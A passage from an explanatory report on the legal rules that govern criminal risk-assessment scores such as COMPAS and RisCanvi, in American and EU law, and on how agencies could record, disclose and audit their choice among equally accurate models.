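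States can also go further. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025, five days after the Justice Department's repeal. It covers employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting. Lenders sued to block the rule on 3 September 2026, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. They say that in housing and home lending it requires a business to prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching its goal existed. If they are right, the rule gives the business the burden of proof that plaintiffs usually bear under federal law, and is stricter than the reasonable search that Black and colleagues propose.

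The lenders claim that the rule violates equal protection and conflicts with federal law, because the safest way to comply would be to consider race. No judge had ruled when Romero reported the suit on 4 September. A decision for the lenders could discourage searches for fairer models well beyond New Jersey.

### Secret scores at sentencing: State v. Loomis

The leading American case on COMPAS concerns due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, rather than disparate impact. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years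 of extended supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He also objected that COMPAS judged him by data about groups rather than as an individual, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

The court addressed secrecy by reasoning that COMPAS used public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check and correct the information about himself. Checking would help a defendant whose file contains a wrong arrest date, but not one whose file is correct and whose score depends on a questionable weight. It also cannot show a defendant that an equally accurate formula would have given a lower score.

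The parties disagreed about whether COMPAS treated sex as a risk factor or used it only to compare men with men and women with women. The court did not need to settle this. It held that taking sex into account served accuracy, because men and women reoffend at different rates, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. He had not brought an equal protection claim.

The court did not consider whether a model that ignores sex could be equally accurate. Such a model might exist, but it could make more errors about women with little change in overall accuracy. Suppose a court scores 900 men and 100 women, and a model that ignores sex wrongly labels ten more women as high risk than a model that uses it. The overall error rate is only one percentage point higher, so the model may still count as equally accurate, although its error rate for women is ten points higher.

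The decision limits how Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding, for example, whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, but it cannot be decisive, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that includes the score must also warn the judge that

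- the company has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret,
- the score is based on group data and cannot identify a particular person as high risk,
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population,
- some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and
- its developers made it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

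A judge would not learn from these warnings that equally accurate models may score the same defendant differently. The requirement of independent reasons also makes it harder for a defendant to benefit from such a difference. If the other reasons are enough to support the sentence, an appeals court can conclude that a different score would not have changed it. Loomis's judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that her own court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

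The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts. Decisions elsewhere have made limited changes. In *State v. Walls* (2017), which involved a different tool, a Kansas appeals court held that a man on probation was entitled to see his full assessment, not just a summary. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), Iowa's highest court left the due-process question open because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a lawsuit about parole in New York, a federal court ordered Northpointe to produce confidential material about COMPAS. New York's *Copeland* decision of December 2025 concerned whether the parole board had followed its own rules on low scores, not whether the scores were correct.

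Of these cases, *Flores* comes closest to giving an outsider a way to find an alternative. But it depended on a long civil lawsuit with lawyers and experts, which a defendant awaiting sentencing seldom has.

### Reoffending scores under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the AI Act of 2024 has forbidden anyone in the EU to use an AI system to predict whether a person will commit an offence solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality. Tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of offending or reoffending, but do not rely solely on profiling, are high-risk systems under Annex III. The Act's definition of law enforcement authorities includes those that carry out criminal penalties, so it covers prisons. Whether a score is high-risk or forbidden can therefore depend on what else goes into the assessment.

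An older tool may fall outside the Act. RisCanvi is a logistic regression, and the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some simple uses of that method from the definition of an AI system. CatBoost, its proposed replacement, is more complex and would be much harder to exclude.

The high-risk rules place most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not say how to measure it, and European standards bodies are still working out the details. The measure affects which model looks better, since RisCanvi scores higher on plain accuracy and CatBoost scores higher on balanced accuracy. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer, in this case the prison, instructions that state how accurate the system is.

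The Act also refers to performance for "specific persons or groups of persons". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* reads this as requiring evidence about individuals as well as whole datasets. It argues that if equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for a person, those predictions are unreliable and the deployer should know this. The wording allows that reading, but "specific persons" could also mean kinds of people, such as women or young adults. The duty in Article 13 applies only "when appropriate", and no court has interpreted it.

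These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them because the technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply to Annex III systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

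Systems already in use have longer to comply. The 2024 Act exempted existing high-risk systems until their design changed significantly, but gave public authorities a final deadline of 2 August 2030. According to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amending law also clarifies which systems qualify for this grace period. If RisCanvi counts as an AI system, Catalonia may have until 2030 to comply, unless it significantly redesigns the tool first.

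The Omnibus may help agencies search for fairer models. Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, so a prison could run its own comparison, but it does not require the prison to adopt a fairer model if it finds one.

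Article 86 gives people a more limited right. When a high-risk system plays a role in a decision that seriously affects them, they are entitled to a clear explanation of that role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation concerns the system in use, so the prison could comply without mentioning that another model would have rated the person low risk.

### Indirect discrimination in European law

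European law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits any apparently neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none or that the practice was justified.

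Less discriminatory alternatives matter at this stage because the respondent has the burden of showing that its measure was "necessary". In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, saying that residents tampered with them. The EU's Court of Justice told the Bulgarian tribunal to consider whether less restrictive means would have achieved the company's aims. By the same reasoning, a landlord or employer in the EU might have to explain why it needed its model when an equally accurate one would have disadvantaged fewer people of a particular origin.

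A prisoner cannot easily use this directive. It covers employment, social protection, education, and goods and services including housing, but not sentencing or parole, and its rule on the burden of proof does not apply to criminal procedures. It also excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, so it would not cover the gap in RisCanvi's error rates between Spanish nationals and foreigners unless nationality served as a proxy for ethnic origin.

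Two other European laws do apply to criminal justice. A 2016 directive on police and criminal-justice data forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of rights such as liberty, and the European Court of Human Rights applied that prohibition to early release in *Clift v. United Kingdom* (2010). In *D.H. v. Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma schoolchildren, the court accepted statistics as initial evidence of indirect discrimination and required the government to justify the disparity.

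A prisoner could combine these rulings by using error rates to show a disparity and an equally accurate model to show that the disparity was unnecessary. This would be a new argument, and the prisoner would still have to obtain the data.

### What a defendant could use

None of these laws gives a defendant a right to be scored by an equally accurate alternative model, or even to learn that one exists. The table shows what each law offers.

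| Law | Does it cover criminal risk scores? | Would it reveal an alternative? | Could someone rely on one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection and Title VI | Yes | Only through disclosure in a lawsuit | As partial evidence of intent |
| Disparate impact in American employment and housing law | No | Through disclosure in a lawsuit | Yes, a worker or tenant can win with one |
| *State v. Loomis* | Yes, at sentencing in Wisconsin | No | As a reason to give the score less weight |
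| EU AI Act | Yes, mainly from December 2027 | Not necessarily | It creates no such right |
| EU Race Equality Directive | No | Possibly, when the respondent justifies its model | Yes, in work, housing and services |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Yes | No | As evidence that a disparity was unnecessary |

In an American criminal court, the most practical way to use an alternative model is probably as evidence about the official score. A defence expert with access to local records could fit several models, show that they are about as accurate as the official score and report the defendant's score under each. In Wisconsin, the required warnings already give the judge reasons for caution. If the models disagreed about the defendant, the judge would have another reason, specific to that defendant.

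The judge would not have to accept this evidence, and prosecutors could argue that the expert had selected models that favoured the defence. To answer that objection, the expert would need to set the tolerance and the kinds of model before looking at the defendant's predictions, and then report every qualifying model, including those that rate the defendant high risk.

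## Recording, disclosing and auditing the choice

Neither American nor European law entitles a defendant to learn that an equally accurate score exists. An outsider's knowledge of the choice therefore depends on what the agency wrote down when it chose its model, and on whether anyone can check that record.

### What official guidance asks for

In March 2026, a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a non-partisan think tank, published the *AI User Decision Framework*, voluntary guidance for American police, courts, prisons and community organisations. Under the framework, a tool that influences bail, sentencing or parole is likely to count as a substantial risk, and an agency that wants one should write a memo on its risks and benefits and treat the memo as a public record, apart from confidential details. The agency should also run a pilot of at least six months, log every decision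 in which staff override the tool, and reassess the tool every year. The contract should give independent experts the right to audit the tool.

Under the framework, experts with no ties to the vendor or the agency should compare the tool with "alternative approaches", and the agency should explain why it prefers AI to a method without it. An agency could take this to include rival models, but it could also compare a score only with judges' unaided decisions. Neither the memo template nor the procurement guide covers whether an equally accurate version of the same score would treat people differently. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies*, published in September 2026, applies the framework to three hypothetical cases, one about tools for classifying state prisoners.

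In Canada, the Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice*, published on 22 October 2026, makes 29 recommendations. According to its *Project Overview*, the Commission recommends that Ontario pass a law on AI in criminal justice, sort systems into risk categories, keep a public registry of them, and standardise risk assessments and procurement. A dedicated body would supervise the systems. Until it exists, the province's Inspector General of Policing and other institutions would do some of its work. The Commission also wants accused people and their lawyers to have meaningful access to justice in cases that involve AI.

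A public registry would be a natural place to publish a comparison of alternative models, and standardised assessments could require one, though the overview does not mention such comparisons.

### The entries in a selection record

An agency can fill this gap with a selection record of nine entries. The last column of the table shows whether each entry comes from published proposals or is an inference from research on model multiplicity.

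| Entry | What the agency writes down | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome | The predicted event, the source of the labels and whose outcomes are missing | Inferred |
| 2. Model class and loss | The kinds of model and inputs considered, and the measure of error | Partly published |
| 3. Tolerance | How much extra error is acceptable, who decided this and when | Inferred |
| 4. Alternatives | How the agency searched, what it spent and what it found | Partly published |
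| 5. Reliance | The lowest and highest reliance on each contested input among good models, and the chosen model's | Inferred |
| 6. Disparities | The gap between groups for the chosen model and for the alternatives | Partly published |
| 7. Conflicts | The share of people whose label depends on the choice of model | Published |
| 8. Reason | Why the agency chose this model and what it gave up | Published |
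| 9. Review | The next review date, and events that would bring it forward | Published |

The Council on Criminal Justice asks for accuracy requirements, tests for bias across groups, the reasons for a decision and a yearly review. Black and colleagues proposed recording the requirements a model must meet beyond accuracy and the resources available for the search. One proposal for the EU's AI Act is to report conflicts. The inferred entries cover choices that can change the result without anyone noticing. For example, RisCanvi scores higher than its rivals on plain accuracy but lower on balanced accuracy, so a record that lists only "accuracy" omits the most important decision, which was the choice of accuracy measure.

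The agency should complete the first three entries and choose its measure of disparity before it fits any model. Otherwise it can adjust the tolerance to exclude an inconvenient alternative.

Regular reviews are needed because a score can perform differently in a new place, which is the reason *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* gives for periodic local checks. The study evaluated this widely used risk tool on 131,899 assessments made between 2012 and 2022 and found weak-to-moderate predictive performance. But a yearly review can't be fully up to date. If a score predicts rearrest within two years, each review has to rely on people assessed at least two years earlier.

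### Reporting conflict for each person

For the seventh entry, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes two numbers. The conflict ratio describes one person. If n₁ good models label the person high risk and n₀ label the person low risk, it is

c = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀).

The conflict ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If 70 of 100 models rate a defendant high risk, it is 0.3. The second number, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people in a dataset whose conflict ratio is above a chosen threshold δ. It equals ordinary ambiguity when δ is 0, and raising δ to 0.4 restricts it to people on whom the models are close to evenly split.

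Neither number requires knowing whether the person reoffended, so a prison could calculate a new prisoner's conflict ratio on the day of the assessment.

A few hundred good models may be enough for the calculation. On COMPAS data, a varied set of 500 retrained decision trees gave conflicting labels to 48 percent of people, compared with 52 percent for the complete list of good trees.

Varying the data mattered more than adding models. In an artificial dataset where chance determined half of the outcomes, 10,000 models trained on one file gave far too low an estimate of the conflict, while 200 models, each trained on a different resample of the file, gave an estimate close to the true value.

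But these experiments used wide tolerances. The COMPAS trees could score up to five points below the best on a measure of accuracy that penalises extra leaves, and the tolerance for the artificial data was ten points of accuracy. An agency with a one-point tolerance would have to discard many of its retrained models and might need to train far more than 500 to keep enough. A small set of models can also miss one that disagrees, so a ratio of 0 is weaker evidence than a high ratio.

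The paper's main advice to providers is to give deployers a tool that reports the conflict ratio for everyone they assess, since the provider cannot know who those people will be. Deployers could store a few alternative models for this purpose. When the ratio is high, they should involve a human and not rely on the score alone. The researchers acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act requires of deployers.

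### A sample record

The sample below is for an invented county and uses the earlier example with two inputs, race and prior offences. The losses, reliance ratios and gaps follow from that example, and the entries marked with an asterisk were invented for this sample.

| Entry | Sample |
|---|---|
| Outcome | New conviction within two years of release, from court records; people still in custody have no outcome* |
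| Model class and loss | Linear models using race and prior offences; squared error |
| Tolerance | 1 percent above the lowest loss; set by the county board on 3 February, before any model was fitted* |
| Alternatives | Exact search of all such models; lowest loss 0.834, limit 0.843 |
| Reliance on race | 1.00 to 1.07 among good models; chosen model 1.00 |
| Reliance on priors | 1.16 to 1.43 among good models; chosen model 1.33 |
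| Gap in average scores | 0.42 to 0.78 among good models; chosen model 0.42 |
| Conflicts | 21 percent of people have conflicting labels; 9 percent have a conflict ratio above 0.3* |
| Reason | The smallest gap within the tolerance, and people with the same record get the same score |
| What the county gave up | A loss 1 percent above the lowest; more reliance on priors than in the most accurate model |
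| Review | 1 March next year, or earlier if the vendor changes the model* |

In the chosen model, race has no weight and priors have a weight of 0.35. The 21 percent figure is based on the assumptions that priors follow a bell curve within each racial group and that the county labels everyone with an above-average score as high risk.

A defence lawyer could use this page to show that an accurate score did not need race, and that the county accepted more reliance on priors to get a smaller gap. If local police record one group's offences more often than another's, the lawyer can argue that the county chose wrongly. The page also shows that about one person in five would get a different label from some equally accurate model, so the lawyer can ask whether the client is one of them.

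### How an evaluation can flatter a score

A record can mislead by omission even if every figure in it is correct. For example, a vendor could accurately report that the share of high-risk labels that proved right in Broward County differed by only 4 percentage points between Black and white defendants, but leave out that the false positive rates differed by 21 points.

How fair a score looks also depends on the cutoff and on whether one compares error rates by their difference or their ratio. When Flores and colleagues raised the COMPAS cutoff, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio between the rates grew. Someone who wants COMPAS to look fairer can therefore raise the cutoff and report the difference, while a critic can report the ratio at the same cutoff.

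*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) cites work by Simson and colleagues in which one model received very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices. Anyone who can make those choices after seeing the results can "hack" the fairness measure.

The best protection is for an agency to fix the measures, cutoff and groups in advance and report every evaluation it ran, including the unfavourable ones. A dated plan is more convincing if somebody outside the agency holds it.

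### When the same model flags different people

The same model, evaluated in the same way, may give different results because computers round numbers as they calculate, and many systems keep fewer digits to save time. If a person's score is very close to the cutoff, a difference in rounding can change the label.

Zhang and Chu measured this by keeping the model, records, cutoff and audit code the same and changing only how the computer ran the model. They used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, but none on criminal justice. Most of their results are for a small language model that answered a yes-or-no question about each record. The table shows how many of its 204,204 decisions differed from those made with the most precise arithmetic.

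| How the model ran | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit arithmetic | 0 |
| Faster arithmetic, first type of graphics chip | 41 |
| Faster arithmetic, second type of graphics chip | 39 |
| 8-bit numbers in a common serving program | 3,654 |

The two chips changed mostly different decisions, with only about 22 changed by both. The 8-bit setting changed 1.8 percent of all decisions and 4.1 percent of those about hospital readmission. That setting also rounds the model's weights and uses different software, so the arithmetic is not the only possible cause.

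The 8-bit setting also changed the result of an audit. A larger language model that predicted who was employed selected 45 percent of people under strict arithmetic and 54 percent under the 8-bit setting. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, and the gap in their error rates fell from 5.2 to 3.9. With a limit of 5 points on each gap, the model failed both tests under strict arithmetic and passed both under the 8-bit setting.

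The 8-bit version was not necessarily fairer. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the first gap under the 8-bit setting was 5.4 points, and the model failed that test again. At the cutoffs fixed in advance, every pass-or-fail result that changed was so close to the limit that another sample of people might have reversed it. Changing only the arithmetic reversed no results in the planned tests, while retraining a small neural network with a new random seed reversed 6 of 60.

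The problem is therefore minor for most risk scores now in use. A points system that adds small whole numbers is unaffected except in the crudest number formats, and changes in arithmetic alone never altered a logistic regression's decision. An agency that buys a neural network or a tool based on a language model should add the hardware, software version and number format to its record. Zhang and Chu also warn of "contract shopping", in which the organisation under audit picks the settings that let it pass. They want the auditor to name the permitted settings before scoring, run each twice and report the full range of results.

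### Vendors who refuse access

An agency can record only what it can find out. According to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*, members of the House of Lords heard that British public bodies often know little about the systems they buy because sellers insist on confidentiality. *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), a Stanford report, reports that thousands of under-resourced American agencies lack the expertise to evaluate AI tools, and that vendors market directly to practitioners.

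The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to settle access before signing a contract. If the vendor rejects the required terms, it advises them to look for another vendor or reconsider using AI. This is good advice for a new purchase but less helpful to an agency midway through a long contract.

Such an agency can still complete much of the record. It can measure the score's loss and disparities by matching the scores it received to later outcomes. It can also fit its own models to the same records and see whether any are as accurate with smaller disparities, as Coston and colleagues did for COMPAS. But to measure reliance, it has to run the vendor's model on scrambled inputs. A vendor could allow this without revealing its formula, so an agency should ask for it even if it can't get the weights.

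### Staff who ignore a warning or defer to the score

A conflict ratio helps a prisoner only if someone acts on it. The Council on Criminal Justice defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on an algorithm's output without enough critical evaluation. Its framework calls for training on this bias, screens that show the output as a recommendation alongside the information behind it, and a written reason for every override.

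Frequent warnings are easy to ignore. The COMPAS experiment suggests that a prison would flag about half of all cases if it flagged everyone on whom at least one good model disagreed. A higher threshold would produce fewer flags, each marking wider disagreement among the models. The agency should choose the threshold partly by how many cases its staff can examine properly.

An auditor can use the override log to check whether the flags have any effect. Suppose staff override the score in 5 percent of both flagged and unflagged cases. Either they are ignoring the flags, or they are looking more closely at flagged cases and finding no more reason to disagree with the score. The auditor can tell which by reading a sample of the files. The log should also break overrides down by group, since judges in Kentucky overrode scores at different rates for Black and white defendants.

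### What the record costs

Computing is the cheapest part of this work. At the rental prices that Zhang and Chu used, scoring a million records with the smaller language model cost $42.49 under strict arithmetic and $5.63 under a common faster setting. At the strict rate, a county would pay about 42 cents to rescore 10,000 people, and less with a simple risk score, which needs far less computing than a language model.

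A six-month pilot, independent validation and a yearly reassessment require staff time and outside experts that a small county may not be able to afford. The Council on Criminal Justice leaves open how such agencies would find independent expertise, and whether states or professional associations should provide shared reviews. Counties that use the same score could search together for equally accurate alternatives, but each would still need to test any they find on its own population.

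Gaming is a concern mainly when an agency publishes the weights, because people could then adjust their answers to questions about work or attitudes, though not their criminal records. The selection record can leave the weights out, and knowing that reliance on priors lies between 1.16 and 1.43 doesn't help anyone cheat. Agencies have more opportunity to game the record than defendants do. They can set the tolerance close to zero, which leaves almost no alternatives to report, or use a set of near-identical models, which produces hardly any conflicts. An outside auditor can expose both by repeating the search with a different tolerance and more varied models.

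Litigation is the hardest cost to estimate. A record showing that a county rejected an equally accurate score with smaller racial gaps could help a plaintiff who alleges intentional discrimination. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the county not to search for such scores, especially if courts adopted Scherer, King and Mrkonich's rule, under which employers that never searched would not be liable for past harm.

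But a dated record can also protect the agency by showing what it could have known when it chose a model, since a fairer one can often be identified only after the outcomes are known. Failing to give reasons is also a legal risk. New York's parole board had a decision overturned on appeal after it departed from a low COMPAS score without explaining why. Legislators could give agencies more reason to search for fairer models by protecting those that search reasonably and publish what they find.

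Telling people about conflicts would lead more of them to challenge their scores, since one person in five in the sample record could point to a model that disagrees. The county could limit these challenges by guaranteeing a review only above a stated conflict ratio. A threshold of 0.3 would cover 9 percent of people instead of 21, but a defendant whom a quarter of the good models rate low risk would not be guaranteed a review.
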